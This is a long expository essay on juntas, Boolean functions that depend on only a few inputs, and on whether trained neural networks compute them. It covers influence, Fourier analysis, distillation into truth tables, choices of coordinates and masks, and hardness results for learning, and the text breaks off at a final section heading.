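# Whether trained neural networks depend on only a few inputs: juntas, truth tables and feature relevance

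## What a junta is, and what it means for a network to compute one

In theoretical computer science, a junta is a function of many inputs whose value depends on only a few of them. The name comes from a comparison with voting, which Minzer (2021) explains in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*. Each person votes 0 or 1, and a function turns the votes into an outcome. If only a few people's votes affect the outcome, those people are a junta in roughly the political sense.

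The notion applies to neural networks because a network is also a function of many inputs. If a trained network with a hundred inputs computes a function of only three of them, a list of those three inputs and a table with eight rows can replace it, and a person can check the table row by row. Whether trained networks compute such functions depends partly on what "compute" means.

### Relevant inputs and truth tables

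A Boolean function f takes d bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. Below, an "input" is one of the d positions and an "example" is a full string of d values. An input is relevant to f if f takes different values on at least one pair of examples that differ only in that input. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003), in *Learning Juntas*, call f a k-junta when it has at most k relevant inputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024), which raises the question for neural networks, instead uses the formula f(x) = h(x_S), where S is a set of k inputs, x_S is the part of the example x on those inputs, and h is a function of k bits.

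The two definitions agree. Let R be the set of all relevant inputs. If two examples match on R, we can turn one into the other by flipping the bits where they differ, one at a time. Those inputs are all irrelevant, so no flip changes f. It follows that f has the same value on both examples and depends only on x_R. Conversely, any S that works in the formula must contain R, so R is the smallest set that works. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) calls the size of R the effective dimension of f. A 3-junta is also a 4-junta, because we can always add an irrelevant input to S.

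As a running example, take d = 100 and

f(x) = (x7 AND x23) XOR x61.

AND is 1 when both of its arguments are 1, and XOR is 1 when exactly one of them is. So the output copies x61, except when x7 and x23 are both 1, and then it is the opposite of x61. The truth table lists the output for each of the 2^3 settings of the relevant inputs:

| x7 | x23 | x61 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
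| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A table over all 100 inputs would have 2^100 rows, about 10^30, and would contain nothing more.

Being a junta is a property of the function, not of the formula used to write it. Appending "OR (x5 AND NOT x5)" to the formula above adds x5 to the formula but doesn't make it relevant to the function. In *Open problem*, Blum considers it an advantage that juntas are defined semantically, whereas decision trees and logical formulas are defined syntactically.

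Avrim Blum proposed the problem of learning juntas in 1994, and returned to it with Pat Langley in 1997, as a clean model of learning when most of the available information is irrelevant. Mossel and colleagues give the example of a long DNA sequence whose label depends on a small, unknown part of it. The learner receives random labeled examples and must work out the function. According to *The Junta Problem* (2009), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, people worked on the problem for years before it had its present name, and Lisa Hellerstein was involved at its beginning.

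Finding the right set of inputs is the hard part. With 100 inputs there are 161,700 sets of three, and trying every set of k inputs out of d takes about d^k time. Mossel and colleagues reduced this to roughly d^(0.7k) for uniformly random examples. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) puts the best later result at about d^(0.6k), so the exponent still grows in proportion to k.

### Influence, and why correlation can miss a relevant input

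An input is either relevant or irrelevant, while its influence measures how often it affects the output. The influence of an input is the probability that flipping it changes the output when every example is equally likely, and the total influence is the sum of the influences of all inputs. *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's* (Keller and Lifshitz, 2017) defines both this way.

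In the running example, flipping x61 always changes the output, so its influence is 1. Flipping x7 changes the output only when x23 is 1, which happens half the time, so x7 has influence 1/2, and by symmetry so does x23. The other 97 inputs have influence 0, so the total influence is 2. Minzer also describes the total as the average number of single flips that would change the output on a random example. Three flips change it when x7 and x23 are both 1, two when exactly one of them is 1, and one when neither is, so the average is (3 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.

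When examples are drawn uniformly, an input is irrelevant exactly when its influence is zero, as Ghoukasian and Kratsios note. In a k-junta, a relevant input changes the output on at least one of the 2^(k−1) settings of the other inputs in S, so its influence is at least 1/2^(k−1). A relevant input of a small junta therefore cannot have a very small influence, though one in a function of 100 relevant inputs can. The total influence of a k-junta is at most k, a standard fact that *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) starts from.

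An input can matter to f without being correlated with the output. The output is 1 in two of the four rows of the table with x7 = 0 and in two of the four with x7 = 1, so x7 has no correlation with the output. The same count for x23 gives the same result. Even someone who knows both x7 and x23 can predict f no better than chance. The output does match x61 in six of the eight rows. An analyst who screened the hundred inputs one by one for correlation would keep x61, throw out two inputs that matter, and end up with a rule that is wrong a quarter of the time.

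The algebra behind this is worth seeing once. Replace each bit by a sign, writing y for +1 when the bit is 0 and −1 when it is 1, and do the same for the output. The running example becomes

F = ½·y61 + ½·y7·y61 + ½·y23·y61 − ½·y7·y23·y61.

This is the function's Fourier expansion, a sum of products of signs. The correlation between the output and a single input is the coefficient of the term containing only that input. The sum has no such term for y7 or y23, so their correlations with the output are zero. By a formula in Minzer's lecture, an input's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain it. Each squared coefficient is 1/4. Since y61 is in all four terms and y7 and y23 are in two each, their influences are again 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

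In this example, finding x61 makes the hidden inputs detectable. Among examples with x61 = 0, the function is x7 AND x23, which equals 1 half the time when x7 is 1 and never when x7 is 0. Mossel and colleagues build their learning algorithm on this step of finding one relevant input, fixing its value, and searching again. But the step can't start on a parity of three inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, because no single input or pair of inputs has any correlation with the output.

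### The same function as weights and as a table

The eight-row table and a network that computes the running example are two representations of the same function. Boix-Adserà defines a class for each kind of representation. The first contains neural networks that "implicitly compute" a k-junta, where the only description of the function is a long vector of weights. The second contains pairs (S, h), where S is a set of k inputs and h is a truth table with 2^k rows. In this explicit form, the running example is the set {7, 23, 61} and the eight bits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.

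A very small network can compute the same function. Let a = max(0, x7 + x23 − 1), which equals x7 AND x23. Let b = max(0, a + x61 − 1), and let the output be a + x61 − 2b. The relevant inputs are easy to see in this network because the other 97 have no weights. Training rarely produces weights that are this easy to read. If we add two units that both compute max(0, x5 + x80), with output weights +1 and −1, their contributions cancel on every example and the function stays the same, but x5 and x80 are now connected to the output by nonzero weights. In a network with thousands of units, the cancellation may involve all of them at once, and we can't determine which inputs are relevant just by looking at the weights.

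The explicit form becomes impractical as k grows, because the table doubles in length with each additional relevant input. It fits in a paragraph at k = 3 but has more than a billion rows at k = 30.

Turning the first representation into the second is a case of distillation, which means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that gives nearly the same outputs. Boix-Adserà's definition of distillation builds on the classical definition of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In PAC-learning, the learner receives n examples drawn from an unknown distribution D, along with their labels f(x), where f is an unknown function from a class F. It must return a function g from a class G. The error of g is the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) on a fresh example x from D. An algorithm succeeds if, for every f in F and every D, this error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

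PAC-distillation has the same requirement as PAC-learning, but the algorithm also receives f itself, for instance as the weights of a network, so only D is unknown. Distillation is never harder than learning, because an algorithm given f can compute the labels and then run the learning algorithm. When F and G are the same class, distillation is trivial because the algorithm can return f unchanged, so all the difficulty is in translating from one kind of representation to another.

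For juntas, the two tasks differ widely in how much computation they take. Researchers conjecture that learning a k-junta from noisy examples takes on the order of d^k operations. But someone who can run the network on inputs they choose can recover S and h in a number of steps whose exponent on d does not grow with k. Blum had noted that the learning problem becomes easy once the learner may pick the examples, and Boix-Adserà presents the junta result as a warm-up that follows from earlier work of this kind. Recovering S and h this way requires no samples from D, and if the network computes a k-junta, the recovered pair has zero error whatever D is.

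### Three meanings of "computes"

That proviso can mean at least three things, and they are easy to run together.

The strictest is exact dependence: there is a set S of k inputs such that, on every one of the 2^d examples, the network's output is a function of x_S. This is the definition of a k-junta, applied to the network. (A network's raw output is usually a real number, so one also has to fix a threshold that turns it into a bit.)

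A weaker claim is that the network agrees with some k-junta on most examples. The distance between two Boolean functions is the probability that they disagree on a random example. A function is ε-close to a class of functions if its distance from the nearest member is at most ε, the convention in *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021). Much of the literature, including *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (Bao, Gao and Yao, 2026), measures this distance over uniformly random examples. Any other distribution also works, but it has to be stated because the distance can depend on it.

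The running example is at distance 1/4 from the nearest 1-junta, x61. Surprisingly, it is no closer to the nearest 2-junta. Adding x7 to x61 determines the output when x7 is 0, but x61 alone was already correct in that case. When x7 is 1, the output depends on x23, which is still missing. The error falls only when both x7 and x23 are included with x61, which reduces it to zero.

A function can be arbitrarily close to a junta and still depend on every input. In the AND of 100 inputs, every input is relevant, since flipping any one of them in the all-ones example changes the output from 1 to 0. Yet the function agrees with the constant 0, a junta on no inputs, everywhere except on that single example. Its total influence is very small, and its closeness to a junta is an instance of a general theorem. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1998, as Keller and Lifshitz recount, that a function with total influence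 at most M is ε-close to one that depends on a number of inputs exponential in M/ε, however large d is. Low total influence is therefore evidence that a function is close to a junta, but not that it depends on only a few inputs.

The remaining claim is that, for each example, a few inputs suffice to fix the output, whatever values the others take. Such a set is a sufficient reason for that example's output. In the running example, if x7 = 0 then x7 and x61 are a sufficient reason, and x23 could be anything. The set may change from one example to the next. Suppose six inputs encode a number from 0 to 63 in binary, and the output copies whichever of 64 further inputs has that number. Seven inputs fix the output on any example, but 70 inputs are relevant, and no small junta approximates the function well. Even the best junta that uses the six inputs encoding the number and half of the other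 64 errs on a quarter of uniform examples. Boix-Adserà proves the paper's main result for decision trees, which behave the same way because only the inputs along one path from the root matter on a given example.

Exact dependence on k inputs implies both of the weaker claims, but neither of those implies the other. The address function has small sufficient reasons everywhere and is far from every small junta. The AND of 100 inputs is extremely close to a constant, but on the all-ones example all 100 inputs are needed to fix its output. If the network depends on exactly k inputs, it can be replaced by one truth table that gives the right output on every example. With closeness, a table is right on all but a fraction ε of examples from the stated distribution, and the task becomes what Boix-Adserà calls agnostic distillation, in which the aim is to do nearly as well as the best junta rather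 than to match the network. If only the per-example claim holds, there may be no small table at all, even though every output has a short explanation.

Boix-Adserà's junta result requires the network to agree with a junta on every example. The paper does not define "implicitly compute" separately, but a guarantee of zero error under every distribution could not hold otherwise. Le and Weber (2026) make this reading explicit in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, a follow-up that distils networks into models for graph problems. They say that a network computes an algorithm when the two agree on all inputs of the given size.

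The theorem assumes exact dependence, and Boix-Adserà does not show that networks trained on real data satisfy this assumption. He warns against expecting arbitrary networks to distil into anything simple, and acknowledges that networks "can and do learn functions that are not given by small decision trees". Since any k-junta can be written as a tree of depth k, those functions are not small juntas. For the experiments, Boix-Adserà generated random decision trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 inputs, trained a five-layer network on 100,000 random examples labelled by each tree (a million at depth 5), and then recovered a tree from the network. With the widest search at depth 5, the recovered trees were correct on 97 to 100 per cent of inputs. A tree of depth 5 can test at most 31 different inputs, so the labels in these experiments came from a junta by construction. Boix-Adserà leaves experiments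 beyond such synthetic settings to future work.

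## Choosing the coordinates and the inputs on which dependence is judged

Whether a function depends on only a few inputs can change with the coordinates we use to describe the data. Take the function of 100 real numbers that returns 1 when their sum is positive and 0 otherwise. All 100 inputs are relevant, because with the other 99 at zero, moving any one of them from −1 to 1 changes the output. Now rotate the axes so that the first new coordinate is z1 = (x1 + x2 + … + x100)/10. The function equals 1 exactly when z1 is positive, and the other 99 new coordinates have no effect. A rotation can also turn a junta into a function of many inputs. Whether x1 is positive depends on a single old coordinate, but x1 is a weighted sum of several new coordinates, and after most rotations it is a weighted sum of all 100.

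The same trick works with bits. We can replace x1 with z1 = x1 XOR x2 XOR … XOR x100 and keep the other 99 bits. This loses no information, because XORing z1 with the other 99 bits gives back x1. The parity of the original bits, which depended on all 100 inputs, is now the single bit z1, and the function that returned x1 is now the parity of all 100 new bits.

The claim that a network depends on few inputs has meaning only once someone fixes the coordinates, and only if there are limits on which coordinates they may choose. Without limits, every network is a 1-junta, because an analyst can use the network's own output as a coordinate. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, describe the map from raw inputs to features as "morally simpler than the original f", which is a loose limit of this kind. The analyst also has to choose the coordinates before running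 the test.

### Columns, pixels, masks and internal features

The columns of a table are the easiest case. Each has a name and can change while the others stay fixed, and the table's owner can stop collecting irrelevant ones.

For images and text, *ProxySPEX* (2025) treats inputs at a chosen granularity as features, such as image patches or tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads). An image network receives pixels, so using them as features requires no further assumption, but the same pixel may belong to a dog's ear in one photograph and to grass in the next. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) shifted an image sideways by five pixels, which left its category intact but sharply lowered pixel-by-pixel measures of its shape. A network that recognises objects wherever they appear has to respond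 to pixels all over the image, so nearly every pixel is relevant, even if a small patch decides each prediction.

One way around this is to study a single example and ask which of its parts matter. *SPEX* (2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A mask is a string of six bits, one per word, and a 0 replaces the word with a placeholder. The model's output is then a function of the 64 possible masks, so the definition of a junta applies directly. Studies of language models often take this form for that reason. The result holds only for that sentence, and the method compares each word with only one alternative, the placeholder.

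Which inputs count as relevant depends on the value that replaces a masked input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) uses black patches for images, the string UNKWORDS for text and column means for tables. On one brain scan, a network correctly predicted "tumor" from the full image, but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered regions that contained no evidence of the tumour and left the tumour visible. In mask coordinates, those regions are relevant inputs. The opposite error can occur when a patch is already black, since blacking it out changes nothing and its mask bit is therefore irrelevant whatever the network computes.

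In a linear model with output w·x + b, replacing x_i by the fill-in value c_i changes the output by w_i(c_i − x_i), so replacing an input with a huge weight has no effect when its value equals the fill-in. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared eleven fill-ins on image classifiers, including zeros, noise and local averages. The ones that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. For most fill-ins, the classifiers confidently assigned a class to an image made only of fill-in. Picard and colleagues then optimised a fill-in for each network, which eased the trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data. Sridhar and colleagues instead corrected the outputs with an added linear layer. That improved the explanations, but the corrected model is a different function from the network and may have a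 different relevant set. No one has found a neutral fill-in, so the meaning of a mask coordinate depends partly on the value chosen. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the way of removing inputs is one of only three choices that distinguish 26 published explanation methods.

The most ambitious option is to use the network's internal features as coordinates. Boix-Adserà collects the activations of all internal neurons into a vector φ(x) and assumes that each important feature g is a linear function of it, g(x) = w·φ(x). A network whose output depends on only two such features is a 2-junta in them, even if each feature depends on thousands of pixels. Researchers usually look for these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

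Researchers disagree about whether such a dictionary reflects the network itself or accidents of the autoencoder's training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in the random seed shared 30 per cent of their features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that the dictionary is unique if activations are sparse sums of well-behaved directions and the inputs produce every combination of those directions. Under those conditions, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly needs at least twice as many features for some inputs. In two embedding models, they found that about 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders of size 4,000 had matches in every larger autoencoder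 they trained, up to size 131,000.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Many features recurred in nearly every run and carried most of the signal, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. A relevant set made of recurring features could therefore describe the network, but one that includes unstable features may change with the autoencoder's random seed even though the network stays the same. The unstable features from different runs still spanned nearly the same subspace, so for those features it is better to judge dependence on the subspace than on single coordinates.

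### Functions of a few linear combinations

Defining juntas by subspaces removes the dependence on the choice of axes. In *Is your function low-dimensional?*, De, Mossel and Neeman (2018) call f a linear k-junta if f(x) = g(u1·x, …, uk·x) for k unit vectors u1, …, uk and some function g of k numbers. Some authors call f a "subspace junta" because it depends on x only through its projection onto the subspace those vectors span. Statisticians call f a multi-index model and g its link function. When k = 1, they call f a single-index model, and the sign of a sum is an example. An ordinary k-junta is a linear k-junta whose directions lie along k of the axes. Any network whose first layer has r units, trained or not, computes a function of r linear combinations of its inputs, so the property is interesting only when k is well below both r and the number of inputs.

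Some of the Boolean theory carries over. The smallest subspace corresponds to the relevant set, and correlation can miss it in the same way. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the output is y = g(z) with z = u·x. Bruna and Hsu show that the average of y·x is then E[g′(z)]·u, which points along the hidden direction u unless the average slope of g is zero. The average slope is zero for g(z) = z², so correlation misses u, as it missed x7 in the running example. A second-order statistic, the average of y(xxᵀ − I), recovers u in that case. It fails for g(z) = z³ − 3z, much as statistics on pairs of inputs fail to detect a parity of three.

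A truth table cannot list a function of k real numbers, because the inputs have infinitely many settings. Without some smoothness, the function can also vary arbitrarily between any two settings. De and colleagues divide the plane into very thin parallel strips and give each strip a random output. The resulting function is a linear 1-junta, but far-apart queries almost never land in the same strip, so the answers look random. They therefore assume a bound on the surface area s, which is the size of the boundary between the outputs 0 and 1, weighted by the Gaussian distribution. A tester can then distinguish linear k-juntas from functions far from all of them with a number of queries polynomial in k, s and 1/ε, regardless of the total number of inputs.

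Specifying directions takes more information than specifying inputs. Three inputs out of 100 take about 17 bits to specify, whereas a single direction in 100 dimensions takes 100 real numbers. De and colleagues can recover g up to a rotation with a number of queries that does not depend on the number of inputs d, but any method that writes out the directions themselves needs more queries as d grows.

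Learning from examples alone is harder still, and most results assume Gaussian inputs. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, relax this assumption to allow any distribution under which events that are very rare for a Gaussian are still rare. They consider Boolean functions of k halfspaces (a halfspace is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary). Their algorithm has error at most 1 + c times that of the best such function, plus ε. The exponent on d grows roughly as k⁵/c⁴, whereas earlier exponents were exponential in k/c.

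### When the data never separate two inputs

So far we have assumed that every combination of inputs can occur, but in real data many never do. In the running example, f(x) = (x7 AND x23) XOR x61, if column 90 is a copy of column 7 in all the data, then (x90 AND x23) XOR x61 fits the data equally well. The sets {7, 23, 61} and {90, 23, 61} are therefore each enough to determine the output on the data, but their overlap, {23, 61}, is not.

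In the Boolean case, the relevant set was unique because we could flip irrelevant bits one at a time. That proof fails here because flipping x7 alone produces an example that never occurs in the data. Bruna and Hsu need the corresponding condition for subspaces, which is that the intersection of all sufficient subspaces must itself be sufficient. This holds, for instance, if the possible inputs fill an open convex region. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* assumes that each bit has at least some minimum probability of being 0 and of being 1, whatever the values of the others. A copied column violates this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, an irrelevant input that tends to agree with a relevant one will correlate with the output. The paper's algorithm therefore fixes the values of an input's neighbours, the inputs it directly depends on, before measuring its correlation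 with the output. Similarly, Peng and colleagues note that no method can separate two internal features that always occur together.

Logical constraints have a similar effect. In a table with one column for whether someone is a woman and another for whether they are pregnant, some combinations of values are impossible. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) shows that ignoring such constraints can produce redundant explanations, sometimes exponentially many.

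Unlike the data, the network has only one relevant set, and two queries show how it treats the copies. Both queries set x23 = 1 and x61 = 0. The first sets x7 = 1 and x90 = 0, and the second sets x7 = 0 and x90 = 1. If the outputs are 1 and then 0, the network follows column 7 at this setting. If they are 0 and then 1, it follows column 90. If both are 0, it combines the columns with AND, and if both are 1, it combines them with OR. In the last two cases the network has four relevant inputs, though three suffice on the data. Someone who changed one input at a time and used only realistic examples would wrongly find both columns irrelevant, because each copy fixes the other and neither could ever change.

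### Queries on the data and off it

Both queries used examples that never occur, and researchers disagree about whether the answers to such queries matter. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that explanations should not depend on behaviour away from the data, partly because a developer can exploit this dependence. A model can use a protected attribute on real applicants and switch to a harmless rule on artificial ones, so that an investigator who perturbs inputs finds only the harmless rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation". It proposes generating only realistic perturbations, which requires a second model that itself needs checking.

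However, using only inputs that follow the data's distribution can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. An attribution score that preserved the correlations in the data gave weight to body mass index, which was not an input, while a score that broke them gave it none. They conclude that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the world. Whether a network computes a junta is a question about the model, which is a reason to break the correlations.

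In image recognition, unnatural inputs can give misleading results about which features a network depends on. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so researchers built images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks often follow the texture. But *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these images are barely recognisable. With all labels allowed, the networks named the shape correctly 4 per cent of the time on average and the texture 21 per cent. Removing one cue at a time can also mislead, because the removals may destroy different amounts of category information. An earlier comparison of this kind concluded that such networks rely more on shape. When Jiang and colleagues matched the two interventions by how much category information each destroyed, all five convolutional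 networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from distorting shape.

If a network is exactly a k-junta over all possible inputs, it depends on at most k coordinates on any dataset. The converse does not hold, because a network may depend on only three coordinates on every realistic example and behave in a more complicated way elsewhere.

A junta that approximates a network on uniformly random inputs may not approximate it on real data, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a dataset has ten columns with ten categories each, and each column is encoded by ten bits, of which exactly one equals 1. Only 10 of each column's 1,024 bit settings are valid, so a uniformly random string is a valid row about once in 10^20 draws. A network could agree with a junta on 99.99 per cent of uniform strings and disagree with it on every real row. It is therefore sensible to use off-data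 queries to find the relevant inputs and the truth table, then measure the truth table's error on real examples.

### Turning numbers into bits

Most networks take and return real numbers, so a Boolean test needs thresholds for both the inputs and the outputs. Each input needs a threshold that turns its value in each example into a bit, and two values, one on each side of the threshold, to feed to the network in queries. These queries don't test how the network behaves between the two values. If a network raises an alarm when body temperature is below 36 or above 38 degrees, and the queries use only 35 and 39, temperature looks irrelevant. Two patients with the same bits may also have different temperatures and get different outputs, in which case no table over the bits can be right for both. That error comes from the coarse coding and is unrelated to how many inputs matter.

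Using several cuts per column reduces both problems but creates new ones. Three cuts turn one column into three bits, but only four of the eight settings of those bits can occur, because a value above the highest cut is also above the other two. One relevant column may also count as three relevant inputs.

An output threshold can both hide an effect and exaggerate it. With a threshold of 0.5, x5 is irrelevant if flipping it moves a predicted risk from 0.90 to 0.95, but appears decisive if flipping it moves the risk from 0.499 to 0.501. One can instead keep the real-valued output, as *Robust testing of low-dimensional functions* (2020) does for linear juntas with values between −1 and 1, but then the distance between functions has to measure how large disagreements are as well as how often they occur. With more than two classes, a simple choice is one bit per class, equal to 1 when the network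 predicts that class.

### What to write down before testing

Each of these choices can turn a junta into a non-junta or back, and an analyst who tries enough of them will probably find one that gives the desired answer. The remedy is to fix them all in advance. Here are two possible specifications, for an imaginary loan model and for the six-word sentence above:

| | Loan model | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
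| Coordinates | 40 columns, cut at the median; queries use the quartiles | 6 words, each kept or replaced by a fixed placeholder |
| Distribution | past applicants for the error; uniform bits for the queries | all 64 masks, equally likely |
| Output threshold | 1 if predicted default risk exceeds 20% | 1 if the predicted chance of a positive review exceeds 50% |
| Tolerance ε | 0.01 | 0 |
| Largest k | 8 | 3 |

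The tolerance ε has to be smaller than the frequency of the rarer output. If the loan model flags 3 per cent of applicants, then at ε = 0.05 the constant function 0 counts as an approximation, as it did for the AND of 100 inputs. A suitable tolerance also depends on k, because each row of a table over k inputs covers a fraction 1/2^k of uniform examples. At k = 5 that is about 3 per cent, so ε = 0.05 would allow a whole row to be wrong.

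The largest k should be small enough that the test can fail. Every function of six mask bits is a 6-junta, so testing the six-word sentence with k = 6 would establish nothing. A pass at k = 3 would mean that at least half the words have no effect. For the loan model, k = 8 limits the truth table to 256 rows, few enough for a patient person to read.

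## What training does when the task needs only a few inputs

Even if an analyst has fixed the coordinates and thresholds and the training labels come from a k-junta, the trained network may compute a different function. Training has to find the relevant set S from examples alone, which can be very hard, and a network that has found S usually keeps small weights on the other inputs.

### Few examples, but many candidate sets

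A small number of examples is enough to determine the function. Each of the 161,700 sets of three inputs out of 100 has 256 possible truth tables, so there are at most about 41 million 3-juntas. Any two different 3-juntas disagree on a uniformly random example with probability at least 1/8, so a wrong candidate matches the labels of n examples with probability at most (7/8)^n. After 166 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still matches all the labels is below 1 per cent.

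Finding the relevant inputs is the slow part. Brute force checks possible sets of inputs one at a time and rejects a set if two examples have the same values for those inputs but different labels. A laptop can do this quickly for three inputs out of 100. For ten out of 100 there are 1.7 × 10^13 sets, and for ten out of 1,000 there are 2.6 × 10^23.

Mossel and colleagues avoid the full search by writing the function in two ways. One is the Fourier expansion, where a search over short terms finds relevant inputs. The other is an XOR of ANDs, such as (x7 AND x23) XOR x61. Each labelled example then gives a linear equation whose unknowns are which ANDs occur, and solving the equations recovers the whole function. They prove that a function without short Fourier terms can be written with short ANDs. For instance, the parity of three inputs has a single Fourier term of length three but is an XOR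 of single inputs.

Searching all Fourier terms up to length α takes about d^α steps. Solving for ANDs of up to k − α inputs takes about d^(ω(k−α)) steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The two step counts are equal when α = ωk/(ω + 1), which gave about d^(0.704k) steps with the best bound on ω known in 2003. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an internal OpenAI model, includes a proof that ω is at most 9/4, which lowers the exponent to 0.692k. Beretta (2025), in *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions*, credits the current record of about d^(0.6k) to Gregory Valiant and Josh Alman.

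Solving linear equations no longer works when some labels are wrong. A parity on 100 inputs takes roughly 100 equations to solve, and if 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is about one in 38,000. Learning a parity from noisy labels is the hardest part of the junta problem. The running example agrees with the parity of x7 and x61 on 75 per cent of examples, so it looks like that parity with a quarter of the labels wrong. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed in 2006, as Beretta recounts, that a fast algorithm for noisy parities would also learn juntas quickly. The algorithm in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) learns noisy parities in about d^(ωk/3) steps, which is d^(0.75k) with ω = 9/4. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the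 standard conjecture is that no algorithm can learn them with an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

Michael Kearns proved that a statistical-query learner needs on the order of d^k queries to find a parity of k inputs. Each query returns an average over examples, such as the average of the label times x5, with a small error, and the learner never receives single examples. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all uniform examples, so an average that reveals one parity carries almost no information about the others.

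This matters for neural networks because the gradient on a large batch is an average over examples. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) cites several proofs that gradient descent with limited precision takes d^Ω(k) steps on parities, meaning the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. The one exception is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. It can learn parities efficiently if the network is designed to emulate an algorithm that does so, but nobody trains such networks in practice.

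### Lower bounds after the exponential-time hypothesis

The results so far assume uniformly distributed examples. For a learner that must work on every distribution, there used to be a nearly tight lower bound. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022) derived it in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* from Set Cover, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they contain every element.

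A set cover problem can be turned into a problem of finding relevant inputs by making one input for each set and one example for each element. Each element's example has a 1 in the positions of the sets that contain it and 0s elsewhere. These examples are labeled 1, and an added all-zeros example is labeled 0. A table over a set S of inputs can get every label right only if each element's example has a 1 somewhere in S, which means that the sets corresponding to S cover every element. Finding a small relevant set of inputs is therefore as hard as finding a small cover.

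Knowing the whole function doesn't help here, because the function can be the OR of all inputs, which everyone already knows. The OR depends on every input, but it agrees with a k-junta on these examples. So if a network is a junta only on the data, finding that junta may require a search over sets of inputs, even for someone who knows the weights.

Koch and colleagues concluded that no algorithm that must output a k-junta can run in time d^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. They assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-variable clauses, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, with an algorithm that takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n) for n variables, apart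 from a polynomial factor.

The lower bound for juntas has lost its support, but nobody has shown it to be false. The link to Set Cover still holds, but the reason to believe that Set Cover needs so much time is gone. In the post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes the same point about the hypothesis's consequences in general, and adds that the new algorithm does not extend to all problems of comparable difficulty.

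Junta learning itself also remains unsolved despite the wave of AI-written proofs, as far as two sources from late 2026 show. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* had 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of them on learning juntas or noisy parities. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) still gives brute force as the best known method for arbitrary distributions.

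Vardi also gives new evidence of hardness that relies on learning with errors (LWE) instead of the exponential-time hypothesis. LWE is the problem of telling noisy linear equations with a hidden solution from random ones, and much modern cryptography depends on it. In an LWE-based encryption scheme, anyone can encrypt random bits with the public key. This gives unlimited labelled examples for learning the decryption function, with the ciphertext as the input and the original bit as the label.

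Decryption normally reads the whole ciphertext, so it isn't a small junta. Vardi's construction cuts the secret key into blocks. For each block, it adds to every example a table of the values decryption would need for each possible setting of that block. The secret key determines which entry in each table is the right one. The examples become much longer, but decryption now reads only a few entries, always in the same places. An algorithm that learned such juntas quickly would break the encryption.

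Vardi's theorem covers a k that grows slowly with the number of inputs, d. If LWE takes fully exponential time, polynomial-time learning is impossible once k grows faster than log log d · log log log d. At k = log d, any learner needs nearly as much time as brute force, up to a factor of (log log d)² in the exponent. This holds even for learners that may return any function. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic's recent findings include no faster attack on unstructured lattice problems, the kind Vardi uses. The theorem does not cover a fixed k, such as 3 or 10, or uniform examples.

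### How the gradient picks out relevant inputs

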